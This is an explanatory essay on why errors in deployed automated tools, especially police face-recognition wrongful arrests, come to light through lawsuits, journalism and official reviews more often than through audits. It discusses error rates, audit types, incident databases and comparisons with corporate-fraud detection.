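# Why harms from deployed AI tools come to light through lawsuits and journalism rather than audits

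## What does it mean for an AI tool's error to come to light?

Police forces, benefits agencies, lenders and employers use automated tools to help decide whom to investigate, pay, lend to or hire. Some are machine-learning systems, which find statistical patterns in past examples, and others apply simple rules written by an official. Both kinds can harm people, and many of the best-known harms became public through a lawsuit or a news investigation. Fewer seem to have become public through an audit, a planned examination of a tool against a standard, even though audits are largely meant to find errors.

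A tool's deployer is the organisation that uses it on people, and its vendor is the company that builds or sells it. The two are usually separate, and each knows things the other does not.

### A wrong match, from search to dropped charge

In an invented case, a man pays with a stolen card in an electronics shop, and a security camera films him. A detective cuts a still from the footage (the probe image) and asks an analyst to run it through the police force's face-recognition software. The software turns the face into a string of numbers, compares it with the string for every driving-licence and booking photograph in a database, and gives each comparison a similarity score. The thief has no photograph in the database, but the software still ranks the faces, and the highest score belongs to Daniel Price, a warehouse worker who happens to look like him.

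The analyst knows Price's score and rank but nothing else about him. She passes on his name as a lead. The detective shows the shop assistant Price's licence photograph alongside five photographs of other men, and the assistant picks Price. The detective then applies for an arrest warrant, telling the judge about the eyewitness but not about the search. Officers arrest Price at home. He knows he was at work that evening, but he doesn't know how the police got his name.

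Three weeks later Price's lawyer produces the warehouse's clocking-in records, and the prosecutor drops the charge. The detective and the prosecutor now know they had the wrong man. Nobody tells the analyst, who last heard that a witness had agreed with her match. The vendor never learns that the search took place, and neither does any regulator (a public body with legal powers over the tool or its users). Price goes home believing that a shop assistant mistook him for someone else.

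The two human checks in this story are less reliable than they seem. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) notes that guidelines from the Major Cities Chiefs Association, a body of big-city police chiefs, call the expert's comparison of the faces "arguably the most important" step. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), Edakoth, Howard and colleagues showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of good-quality photographs. Some pairs showed two different people whom commercial software had scored as alike. On the hardest of those pairs, the volunteers accepted about a fifth of the false matches. They also rejected a third of the true matches. Trained examiners would probably do better, but many agencies give the job to staff without that training.

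The witness has an even harder task. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, had 104 students memorise a face and then look through line-ups of six photographs. In most of these line-ups, the memorised person was replaced by the software's closest look-alike. The students picked the look-alike 8 or 9 per cent of the time when he came from a database of 500 or 5,000 images, and 20 per cent of the time when he came from a database of 24,000. All the faces belonged to African-American men and all the witnesses came from one university, so the percentages may not carry over to real witnesses. But real witnesses probably also make more mistakes when the database is larger, because a larger database holds a closer look-alike, and police databases hold tens of millions of images. The shop assistant's choice therefore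 adds much less to the case against Price than the judge would suppose.

### Surfaced, confirmed, measured

By the end of the story, several people have evidence of a mistake, but none of it is public. Three further events could follow, and people discussing AI harm often fail to distinguish them.

The error *surfaces* when it first becomes publicly known. Price might ask for his case file, find the search in it and sue, or a reporter might find the search. A court, agency or formal review *confirms* the error when it accepts that the error happened. Someone *measures* it by working out how often errors of that kind occur. Dropping the charge did not surface, confirm or measure the error, since prosecutors drop cases for many reasons and this prosecutor did not have to mention the software.

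An error can come to light long before it is confirmed. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a federal judge in Kentucky refused in November 2026 to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested in 2024 over a cheque fraud. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank. The judge held that an uncorroborated AI match cannot justify an arrest. That holding is legally important, but the court has yet to decide whether the detective relied on the match alone, as Osorio alleges.

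The people who bring an error to light often lack the authority to confirm it. Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, sorted the responses to 1,060 incidents in a public catalogue of AI harms and found that 357 were followed by some investigation. Regulators and other government bodies took part in 220 of those investigations and the media in 77, while the people harmed appear mainly as protesters and plaintiffs. The figures are rough because a language model did most of the sorting, and it agreed with human coders only 79 per cent of the time on who had acted. The catalogue also draws mostly on news stories, so it could not include errors that never came to light.

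A laboratory can bring a tool's errors to light by running thousands of test searches and publishing the error rate, even if no one has been wrongly jailed. A court can confirm beyond dispute that one arrest was wrongful, but people may still not know whether it was one in a hundred or one in a million.

### Counting errors

A *false positive* is a person whom the tool wrongly matches, flags or accuses. A *false negative* is a true case that it misses. Suppose Price's police force runs 1,000 searches in a year, with the software set to return a name only when the similarity score passes some threshold. Suppose also that whenever the right person is in the database, the software returns either that person or nobody. The year might look like this:

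| | Person in the photo is in the database | Person in the photo is not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| **Software returns a match** | 540 correct matches | 20 false positives |
| **Software returns no match** | 60 false negatives | 380 correct rejections |

Price is one of the 20. How bad those 20 errors look depends on the *denominator*, the total they are divided by. They are 5 per cent of the 400 searches for people who were not in the database, 2 per cent of all 1,000 searches, and about 3.6 per cent of the 560 names that the software gave to detectives. All three percentages are correct but measure different things, so a vendor or a critic can pick whichever suits. The false-negative rate has its own denominator, the 600 searches for people who were in the database, and comes to 10 per cent.

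Raising the threshold reduces false positives but causes the software to miss more of the people it should find. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the face-search software in Britain's Police National Database against about 180,000 reference images. With no threshold, the right person came top in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, but a search without a threshold also returns somebody when the right person is absent. At a threshold of 0.9, there were no false positives, but the software missed about 8 per cent of the people it should have found. At 0.8, false positives occurred in 0.04 per cent of searches for White subjects, 4.0 per cent for Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent for Black subjects.

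Database size matters as well. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the false-positive identification rate as the number of false positives divided by the number of searches. If every comparison of two different people has the same chance of passing the threshold, the rate for a whole search is

FPIR = N × FMR

where N is the number of images in the database and FMR, the false-match rate, is the chance for a single comparison. Edakoth and colleagues put modern software below one false match in a million comparisons on good images, with fewer than 1 per cent of true matches missed. One in a million sounds negligible. Against 180,000 images it means 0.18 false matches per search, or roughly one for every five or six searches. Against the 49 million photographs that Michigan police searched in one real case, it means 49 per search. Operators of large databases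 therefore have to set stricter thresholds, or else treat the output as a list of candidates that is almost certain to contain innocent people.

None of these rates can be calculated from a list of known victims. Yu and Wessler, writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in April 2026, named fourteen people whom US police had wrongly arrested after relying on a mistaken face match. Fourteen would be 1.4 per cent of 1,000 arrests based on face matches but 0.014 per cent of 100,000, and the list doesn't show how many such arrests police made.

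The count of fourteen is a minimum. It does not include Osorio, and it would not include Price, who never found out about the search. Part of the list's growth comes from old errors surfacing late, so the growth does not show that errors are becoming more common. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) cited seven confirmed cases, half the ACLU's later figure, but the fourteenth person on the ACLU's list had spent her six months in jail in 2021. False negatives hardly ever surface, because a missed match leaves an unsolved case and no one with a grievance against the software.

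### Who audits, and what they can see

Writers on auditing agree that it matters who the auditor works for, but they use conflicting labels. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls a consultant hired by a company to examine its own system an "external" auditor. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) calls the same consultant a "second-party" auditor, and *AI auditing*, by Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), uses "internal". *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), gives an audit by a firm that Facebook hired as an example of a "third-party" audit. It is simpler to distinguish four kinds of audit: internal, commissioned, official and outside research.

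The vendor's or deployer's own staff carry out an *internal* audit. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) points out that they can see, or at least ask for, anything their organisation holds. But when vendor and deployer are separate, each holds only part of the evidence. Price's police force probably doesn't have the vendor's code, and the vendor doesn't have the force's case files. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that organisations rarely share internal audit findings with outsiders, and that poor documentation and missing system logs hamper auditors of every kind.

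In a *commissioned* audit, an independent body works under a contract that determines what it examines. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory's test, and the laboratory could run the actual police software against real custody photographs. However, the people it searched for were 401 actors, extras and police cadets, whose photographs were in focus and generally of good quality, although the lighting in most was uncontrolled. The laboratory also stated that its test did not cover what officers do to correct the software's bias.

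Regulators, public auditors and government testing bodies conduct *official* audits. Some can legally demand records, so they can see more than any other outsider. Public inspectors, however, tend to act on a complaint or a sign of risk because they lack the staff to inspect everyone, as Raji and colleagues found when they compared inspection schemes in fields from finance to nursing homes. An official test can also omit an important question. NIST had tested face-recognition software for years before it measured differences between demographic groups in 2019, after outside researchers had published such differences in *Gender Shades*.

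*Outside research* covers academics, non-profits and journalists who examine a tool without a contract. They mostly see a black box, meaning only what goes in and what comes out, and they piece together the rest from test queries, records requests and interviews. That may be enough for some questions. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports simulated audits of 1,650 small models trained on synthetic data. When estimating how differently a model treated two groups, the auditor gained more from extra queries and computing power than from seeing the model's inner workings. But the simulated auditor could query the model, and outside researchers can't run test searches on a tool inside a police station without permission.

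Researchers disagree about whether journalism can count as auditing. Raji and colleagues say that oversight by journalists and academics is not conventionally an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) observes that the literature nonetheless cites journalists' investigations as exemplary audits, and Verma and colleagues use the word for the news outlet ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The definition affects any comparison of how errors come to light, because a newsroom's systematic test of a tool can count as journalism, an audit or both. It seems most sensible to count it as both, but not to call a report an audit if it tells one wronged person's story without testing anything.

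Birhane and colleagues also describe a first stage of auditing, "harms discovery", in which the auditor works out what to look for, sometimes from the reports of people already affected. An audit that starts from such reports measures or confirms an error that someone else brought to light.

### Software, misuse and rules

Price's arrest has at least three possible explanations, and they call for different remedies.

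The software may be at fault, perhaps because it gives inflated scores to faces like his, as the British software did for some groups at the lower threshold. Testing the software can reveal this.

The staff may instead have misused a tool that worked as designed. A face search is meant to return the most similar faces, and many police forces tell officers to treat the result only as a lead. Osorio's complaint says the Kentucky department that arrested him had such a policy, and alleges that the detective did not properly verify his identity. In such a case, testing the software would reveal no fault. The auditor would have to examine the deployer, particularly how its staff act on results. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) treats an audit of the deployer as separate from an audit of the provider.

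The third possibility is that everyone followed the rules but the rules were bad. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 forbids police to hold a line-up for a suspect found by face recognition unless they have other evidence against that person. Argueta and colleagues, who quote the law, think it might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. Where no such rule exists, a detective can go straight from search to line-up to warrant without breaking any rule. Benefits systems run the same risk even without machine learning. If an agency programs its computer to flag every claimant whose income varies from month to month, the computer will flag seasonal workers even when it works correctly.

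An auditor who checks whether staff and software obey the rule will pass both. To catch the error, the auditor needs a standard from outside the rule, such as whether the people flagged had done anything wrong. According to *Data Patching* (2026), an audit requires an object to examine, some view of its inputs and outputs, a standard, and someone who can answer for the result. Those conditions are easiest to meet for a single self-contained system, such as face-matching software, but Price's arrest also depended on an analyst, a detective, a witness and a judge.

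## Which channels have exposed errors, as far as anyone has counted?

No one seems to have published a count of who first exposed each known error in an automated tool. Researchers have counted why governments gave up their systems, who investigated after a reported harm, and how campaigns against particular algorithms began. Those counts partly support the claim that lawsuits and journalism expose more errors than audits do, though officials and outside researchers do more than the claim suggests. Corporate fraud is a useful comparison because economists have directly counted who first discovered it, and large companies have long had to pay for audits.

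### What ended a system and what exposed it

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. During 2020 the team asked researchers and campaigners for examples and searched news stories, government documents and organisations' websites. They did not claim to have found every such system. For each one, they noted every factor that seemed to have influenced the decision to pause or cancel it.

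| Factor in the decision | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Government concern about procurement or ownership | 6 |
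| Company withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | 5 |

The factors overlap, with 147 entries for 61 systems, or about 2.4 each.

The most common factor suggests that agencies often noticed for themselves that a system was failing. This is weaker evidence against the claim than it seems, because an agency can lose faith in a system without finding anyone it wronged. For example, a burglary forecast that never helps police catch a burglar will disappoint them even if it harms nobody.

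An agency's doubts about its own tool may also have started with outside reporting. Oregon's child-welfare department had spent four years piloting a tool that predicted which children were at risk of maltreatment. In April 2022 the Associated Press reported that tools of this kind could worsen racial disparities, and a US senator put questions to the department. Two weeks after the story, the department decided to stop using the tool. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) describes the case and accurately classes it as the organisation's own choice, but the classification alone doesn't show that a news story came first.

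Eighteen of the 61 decisions were bans or moratoriums that came before any known use, so they did not follow an error. Many of these were on police face recognition. The more relevant group is the 31 systems that governments cancelled after putting them into use. Critical or investigative media coverage played a part in 17 of those cancellations, and a government review or a legal challenge in 18, so at least four involved both media coverage and a review or challenge. The figure of 18 combines lawsuits with official reviews, some of which were probably audits, so we cannot tell from that figure which of the two was more common. Across all 61 systems, legal action appears more often than critical government review. Redden and colleagues add that almost every system with a critical review also had critical press coverage, but they do not say which usually came first.

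The cause of a system's cancellation can be far removed from the first discovery of its error. Suppose a woman receives a demand for a debt she does not owe and works out that a computer has miscalculated it. She tells an advice centre, which has seen ten similar letters and calls a reporter. The story prompts an official review, and two years later a court stops the system. Redden and colleagues' method would record civil society, the media, a government review and legal action as factors, but it would have no entry for the woman who found the error.

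### Who started the campaigns

Johnson and colleagues built timelines for 40 algorithms. Organisations had already abandoned 24 of them in at least one place, and critics were calling for an end to the other 16. Most of the timelines included a phase that the researchers call "discovery", in which new information became public and set off criticism. People learned that the algorithm was harming someone or, in some cases, only that it existed. For example, Pittsburgh began a predictive-policing pilot in February 2017, and the public learned of it in October 2018, when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University published an evaluation. Students there then began to organise against the pilot and file records requests.

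Johnson and colleagues did not tabulate who made each discovery, but they released their cases as the *Fall of an Algorithm Case Database*, whose short summaries often indicate who exposed the problem. Six summaries describe a lawsuit, six describe tests or analysis by outside researchers, and three describe a news investigation. Several of the chatbot and social-media cases began with user complaints. No summary describes a deployer's own audit exposing a tool that was already in use.

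The six research cases matter because outside research is a form of auditing. In one of them, researchers at Berkeley obtained data on an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. They found a large racial bias, which arose because the algorithm used the cost of a patient's past care to judge who would benefit. The study did not depend on an earlier lawsuit or news report. If such studies count as audits, then audits exposed about as many of these 40 systems as lawsuits did.

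The numbers are small, though, and the selection probably favours research. Johnson and colleagues started from cases in the academic literature, searched mainly in English, and preferred cases with plenty of public documents. They also excluded any algorithm still in use unless someone had called on its owner to abandon it, so they would have missed a tool whose deployer found a fault and quietly fixed it.

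The database also gives roughly how long after release criticism began for 30 of the 40 cases. It took more than a year in 14 of them and less than a month in 6. The quick ones include three chatbots, whose users could see the offending output, and an algorithm that set British exam grades, which students received all at once. The slow ones include face recognition at Rite Aid, an American drugstore chain that began using it on customers in 2012 and stopped after a Reuters investigation in 2020. Johnson and colleagues point out that people who use a product directly usually know it exists, whereas people whom an organisation assesses with one often don't. The database's estimate for a cash-aid algorithm in Jordan is less than a year, but the paper's own timeline puts more than two years between the algorithm's launch and the first interviews by Human Rights Watch.

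### Who investigates, and when

Official bodies appear much more active in Xiao and colleagues' count of 1,060 incidents. Government bodies investigated 220 of the incidents, the media investigated 77, and AI companies investigated 72, with some overlap. There were lawsuits or other formal legal complaints in 176 incidents. People harmed by the system brought most of these, while advocacy groups brought 44 and regulators 23.

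Auditors and oversight boards investigated only 0.8 per cent of the 1,060 incidents, or eight or nine. That probably understates auditing, because Xiao and colleagues grouped investigations by who carried them out. A company's audit of its own product counts under AI companies and a government audit counts under government bodies, so some unknown part of the 220 and the 72 must be audits.

These figures qualify the claim about lawsuits and journalism, since officials investigated nearly three times as many incidents as the media did. But Xiao and colleagues studied what happens after a harm and did not record what prompted each investigation. In one of their examples, the journalist Ko Narin exposed deepfake pornography in South Korean schools. A public outcry followed, and eventually a government investigation into the messaging service Telegram. That investigation is counted as the government's,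 even though the government learned of the problem from the press, or at least acted only after the press had reported it. This order of events is probably common, since public inspectors in many fields act mainly on complaints, but nobody has measured how common.

A news story may also prompt a lawsuit by revealing that a tool was involved, and the lawsuit then confirms or extends what the journalist found. So the 176 legal complaints are no better than the 220 official investigations as a measure of how often each channel exposed an error first.

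The language model that did most of the sorting also scored only 65 per cent at identifying investigators when checked against human coders, and that check covered only about ten investigated incidents. Officials probably did investigate more often than the media, given the wide gap between their counts (220 and 77), but the counts for the smaller categories could easily be wrong by half.

### Catalogues made from news

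The public catalogue that Xiao and colleagues used is an *incident database*. Like others, it consists largely of news stories, so it is a poor guide to how often journalists are the ones who find an error.

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined another large collection, the AI Incident Database, which then held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Members of the public submit media reports through a web form, and editors review them. Aviation inspired the database's founders, but specialist investigators write a detailed account of each aviation accident, while the AI database has no investigators. An incident is therefore unlikely to enter it unless somebody has published something about it. Richards and colleagues argue that news coverage favours surprising or controversial incidents, that only a small fraction of the covered incidents reach the database,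 and that nearly all of the reports are in English. A few people, most of them current or former editors, have submitted hundreds of reports each. The database has seven incidents involving ShotSpotter, a system that police use to locate gunfire, and Richards and colleagues suspect that this partly reflects the interests of a small group of editors.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose that in one year deployers' audits find 60 errors, and wronged people, lawyers and reporters find another 40. The deployers fix their errors quietly, so only 3 of the 60 reach the press, compared with 30 of the other 40. An incident database that included every error reported in the press would contain 33, and audits would account for 3 of those, or 9 per cent, even though they found 60 per cent of all the errors.

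The 9 per cent figure is correct as a measure of how the public learned of the errors it knows about, since 3 of the 33 came from audits, but it is badly wrong as a measure of who finds errors. The claim that harms come to light through lawsuits and journalism is about how the public learns of errors. It is true partly by definition, because an error that a deployer fixes in private has not come to light, so it does not show that audits rarely find anything. Even as a record of publicly known errors, the databases are incomplete, since they can miss an error described in a court filing or an auditor's report if no journalist reported it.

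The public only occasionally learns what deployers and developers find for themselves. In 2017 Amazon abandoned an experimental tool for screening job applicants because of gender bias. It had never deployed the tool, and the public heard about it only afterwards. If nobody had talked, the case would be in no database. Since 2023 the editors of the AI Incident Database have tried to collect official responses from the organisations behind each incident, which might have brought in more such accounts. Richards and colleagues read the 163 reports that the editors had labelled as responses by then, and found that only five were proactive statements by a developer or deployer. One was Microsoft's blog post about its chatbot Tay, whose racist messages on Twitter were already public.

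The studies of campaigns and cancellations have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Johnson and colleagues read every incident in three such databases, and Redden and colleagues searched media accounts along with other documents. All these studies give journalists a prominent role, but they partly count the same news stories, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate sources.

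### Corporate fraud, where audits are compulsory

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) tried to identify who first brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read around 800 news articles on each fraud. In the case of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. At least two people coded each case independently, and the economists recoded all of them a year later. Share prices fell by an average of 20 per cent in the two days around the date they had chosen for each fraud's exposure, which suggests that the dates were usually right.

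Dyck and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010. The table lists the main shares from the article's October 2009 manuscript alongside those from their 2007 working paper.

| Who first exposed the fraud | 2009 manuscript | 2007 working paper |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 17% | 19% |
| Media | 13% | 14% |
| Industry regulators | 13% | 16% |
| Auditors | 10% | 14% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% | 6% |

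The SEC is the US regulator responsible for company accounts and share trading. Auditors rank slightly behind the media in the later version and level with them in the earlier one, so their exact rank depends on how the economists coded a few cases. In both versions auditors exposed a small minority of the frauds, although all of these companies had to have their accounts audited. The percentages may also be based on fewer than 216 frauds. A summary by Dyck and colleagues describes some of them as percentages of the frauds that "external actors" revealed, so they probably leave out frauds that a company's managers disclosed first.

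All 216 fraud cases entered the sample because shareholders had brought a class action, but private litigation exposed only 3 per cent of them. Lawyers typically sued after bad news had pushed the share price down. Counts of AI lawsuits could therefore mislead, because almost every known error could end in court even if lawyers discovered none of them. The media's share rises from 13 to 24 per cent when Dyck and colleagues weight each fraud by the fines and settlements that followed, so journalists seem to concentrate on the largest cases.

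The auditors' share rose from 6 per cent to 24 per cent after the Enron scandal and a new auditing standard in 2002, which gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud. The standard may not explain the whole increase, because other things changed at the same time, including public alarm about fraud. But the increase suggests that auditors find more of a particular kind of wrongdoing when detecting it is clearly part of their job.

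This evidence has a similar circularity problem. Dyck and colleagues found their cases through lawsuits and identified the discoverers from news articles. They would miss a fraud that an auditor stopped before investors heard of it, because it would cause no fall in the share price and no class action. They also acknowledge that an employee may have secretly tipped off some of the people they credit.

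*Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, avoids part of this problem because its cases come from investigators' own files. It covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisation they worked for. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Internal audits uncovered 15 per cent, external audits 2 per cent and management reviews 13 per cent. The media were alerted in only 1 per cent of cases. Some others will have become public through the courts, but a catalogue built from news would probably contain few of the frauds that internal auditors caught.

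It is uncertain how far the comparison applies to automated tools. Errors in tools should be easier to find than fraud, because people rarely hide false matches on purpose, and an auditor can run thousands of test searches to measure how often the software makes them. But an employer loses money to fraud, so it has a good reason to look for it. When a tool wrongly flags someone, most of the harm falls on that person, and the deployer may not notice the error.

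Employees are the largest group in the economists' table and the main source of the ACFE's tips, but none of the AI studies has a separate category for them. If a police analyst noticed that her force's software kept producing bad matches and told a reporter, an incident database would probably record the case as a news investigation.

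## How did wrongful arrests from face recognition become known?

Only a small number of wrongful arrests from face recognition are publicly known in the United States. In most of them, the arrested person was the first to know of the mistake, and a defence lawyer or relative found the proof. A reporter or civil-rights group then told the public, sometimes years later. No audit found the mistake in any of the cases below.

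### From a blurry still to a warrant

As in the invented case of Daniel Price, the software compares a probe image with a database and usually ranks the candidates by similarity score. Some databases include much more than booking and driving-licence photographs. Clearview AI, a popular vendor, has collected billions of images from social media and public websites. Scientists have not agreed on how similar two faces must be to count as a match. Vendors therefore differ widely in how many candidates they show and how closely those candidates resemble the probe image, according to the Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024).

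Clearview's results in one Ohio assault case included the basketball player Michael Jordan and a cartoon. The company's chief legal officer pointed out that the top two results showed the real attacker, who later pleaded guilty. That is a fair defence of this search, but if the database had not included the attacker's photograph, every result would have been wrong.

A similarity score measures how close two faces are on the software's own scale, not the chance that two photographs show the same person. Some officers have treated a result as proof anyway. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found a police report describing an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

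Someone then has to choose among the candidates. In the Detroit case of Robert Williams, a trained examiner for the state of Michigan wrongly picked him out of hundreds of photographs. She later testified that she "loved his facial hair growth pattern", along with his lips and cheeks. The order of the list may also influence an examiner. In a 2012 study by a neuroscientist at University College London, fingerprint examiners made more false matches among the prints that a computer had placed near the top. Comparing faces is a similar task, but the effect may not be the same size.

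Before asking a judge for an arrest warrant, the detective may compare the photographs himself or show the candidate's picture to a witness. In several cases the Post reviewed, police had taken only one of these steps to connect the suspect with the crime.

### Why the witness often agrees with the software

A photo line-up is a useful check when police suspect someone for a reason unrelated to his face, such as his car being near the scene. If he is innocent, he is no more likely than the other men in the line-up to resemble the culprit. But a face search selects a suspect because he resembles the culprit, even if he is innocent. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies eyewitnesses, told the Post that the software may pick someone so similar that many people could not tell the two apart. "Of course they're going to pick him," he said.

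A simple ratio gives the value of a witness's choice as evidence:

strength of the identification = chance of picking the suspect if he is guilty ÷ chance of picking him if he is innocent

In the line-up experiment by Argueta and colleagues, students picked an innocent look-alike about 8 per cent of the time when he came from a small database and 20 per cent when he came from one of 24,000 images. If witnesses pick a guilty suspect half the time, they are about 6 times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one in the first case, and 2.5 times as likely in the second. For a detective who thought guilt and innocence equally likely beforehand, the witness's choice should raise the probability of guilt to about 86 per cent with the small database but only 71 per cent with the larger one. If a database of millions produced a look-alike whom half of all witnesses would pick, their choice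 would add no evidence of guilt. The 50 per cent figure is an assumption, and the students had not seen a crime, but an identification is weaker evidence when the look-alike resembles the culprit more closely.

Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the fourteen wrongful arrests on their list to line-ups of this kind. The list also includes Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested in 2023 when she was eight months pregnant. In a brief in her case, the ACLU (2024) argued that a witness identification based solely on a face-recognition result is inherently suggestive. The ACLU campaigns against police use of the technology, so it has an interest in both its count and its argument, but the experiment supports its reasoning.

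### Christopher Gatlin's sixteen months

In December 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform outside St. Louis. Months later, having run out of leads, a detective named Matthew Shute uploaded a still from a blurry video to face recognition software. A hood and a surgical mask hid much of the attacker's face. The user manual called for a high-quality image, but the software still returned photographs of several people from more than 250,000 booking photographs. One was of Christopher Gatlin, a father of four with no apparent connection to the scene.

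Feldman had a brain injury from the beating and told the officers he remembered very little. In the body-camera footage of the line-up, as described by The Washington Post, Feldman put Gatlin's photograph on the discard pile and pointed to another man. The officers did not immediately accept this, and he brought Gatlin's photograph back, unsure which of the two men to choose. A second detective, Matthew Welle, encouraged him to imagine both men in stocking caps. Feldman then picked Gatlin, and Welle told him to circle the photograph and sign it. The police had no other evidence when they filed their complaint.

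Gatlin could not pay a $75,000 bond. He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off his ankle monitor during a conditional release and had to go back. He thought he had been at home on the day of the attack, but the police first approached him eight months later and he had no proof.

His public defender, Brooke Lima, saw face recognition mentioned in the police report. She had never heard of police using it, so she read up on it and consulted an expert. Then an officer mentioned under oath that he had filmed the line-up. The police report had referred to the recording, but the prosecutor apparently had not noticed. In February 2024 a judge watched the video and immediately barred the identification from court. Lima asked Shute whether he considered his steps a reliable way to identify a suspect, and he answered, "I do not." Prosecutors dropped the charges in March.

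A public defender exposed the weakness of the evidence against Gatlin, and a judge threw it out, but hardly anyone outside the courthouse knew. The Post first reported the case in January 2025, ten months after the charges ended, and Gatlin sued later that week.

### What the other lawsuits added

Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks in February 2019 over a robbery. He sued, and the case reached discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. The documents showed that DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another man, which Parks could not have found out alone. According to Yu and Wessler, the police arrested Parks without waiting for the laboratory results. Woodbridge settled for $300,000 in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing, and the Post found no sign that anyone had charged the other man.

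Robert Williams knew without seeing any documents that the police had the wrong man. Detroit officers arrested him in front of his family in January 2020 over a theft of watches and held him overnight. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones 2026) recounts that they then showed him two surveillance images from the shop, and he told them, "No, this is not me." The press reported his arrest that year, and the ACLU sued for him in 2021. The suit also produced an explanation for the arrest, because the Michigan examiner testified under oath in 2023. In 2024 Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed to require officers to find independent evidence before seeking a warrant for someone the software had identified.

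Relatives and criminal defence lawyers have exposed other mistakes without a lawsuit. Maryland police arrested Alonzo Sawyer in 2022 for an assault on a bus driver, after a probation officer identified him as the attacker under police pressure. Sawyer's wife drove 90 miles to confront the probation officer, who apologised and took back his statement. Quran Reid of Atlanta spent six days in jail that year over thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. His lawyer pointed out that Reid had a mole on his face and the thief did not.

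Robert Dillon and Angela Lipps sued in 2026, and much of what follows is their account. Dillon is a commercial crabber in Fort Myers, Florida. Police accused him of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), a Jacksonville sheriff's employee ran grainy photographs of the suspect through face recognition software, and a restaurant worker then picked Dillon from a line-up. *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect* (Waagmeester, 2026) dates the match to 2023 and the arrest to eight months later.

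Dillon alleges that the officer who applied for the warrant already had good reasons to doubt the match. A McDonald's employee had called the suspect a "regular", but Dillon lived five hours away. A search of licence-plate cameras had also found none of Dillon's vehicles in the area. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) accuses the officer of deliberately omitting these facts from the warrant application, along with the poor quality of the probe image and Dillon's denial. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

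In July 2025, officers arrested Lipps, a grandmother, while she was babysitting outside her home in Tennessee. They had a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, where police were investigating thefts from banks. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), citing her complaint, reports that the software matched the photograph on a fake identity card used by the thief to Lipps's social-media picture. She alleges that she looked nothing like the woman in the banks' surveillance footage. If the card's photograph did not show the thief, even a correct match could have led police to the wrong woman.

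She was in custody for about six months. For part of that time, in Tennessee, she was also held for alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter, so the match may not account for all of it. Prosecutors dropped the bank charges after her lawyer produced records showing she had been in Tennessee, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. She is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million.

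The ACLU's list already included Dillon and Lipps in April 2026, before they sued. It also included Jason Killinger, whom police in Reno, Nevada, arrested in September 2023. In October 2026, *Truck Driver Sues After Being Falsely Identified by Facial Recognition Tech* (Charles, 2026) described a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest in Reno, probably Killinger's. Counting every lawsuit as a discovery would therefore credit the courts with revealing cases that were already public.

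### Searches missing from the file

A wrongly arrested person can blame a face search only if somebody tells them that police ran one. For its October 2024 investigation, the Washington Post asked more than 100 American police departments for their records. Thirty supplied arrest records, covering more than 1,000 criminal investigations over four years. Reporters checked whether public court documents mentioned face recognition, then contacted the defendants or their lawyers where they could. The vast majority of those they reached did not know that police had used it.

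In their reports, officers often attributed an identification to something other than face recognition. Some wrote that they had identified a suspect "through investigative means". Police in Coral Springs, Florida, attached a message to each search result: "Please do not document this investigative lead." A senior officer there said the department would disclose the search if asked during a prosecution, but a defendant who doesn't know about the search has little reason to ask.

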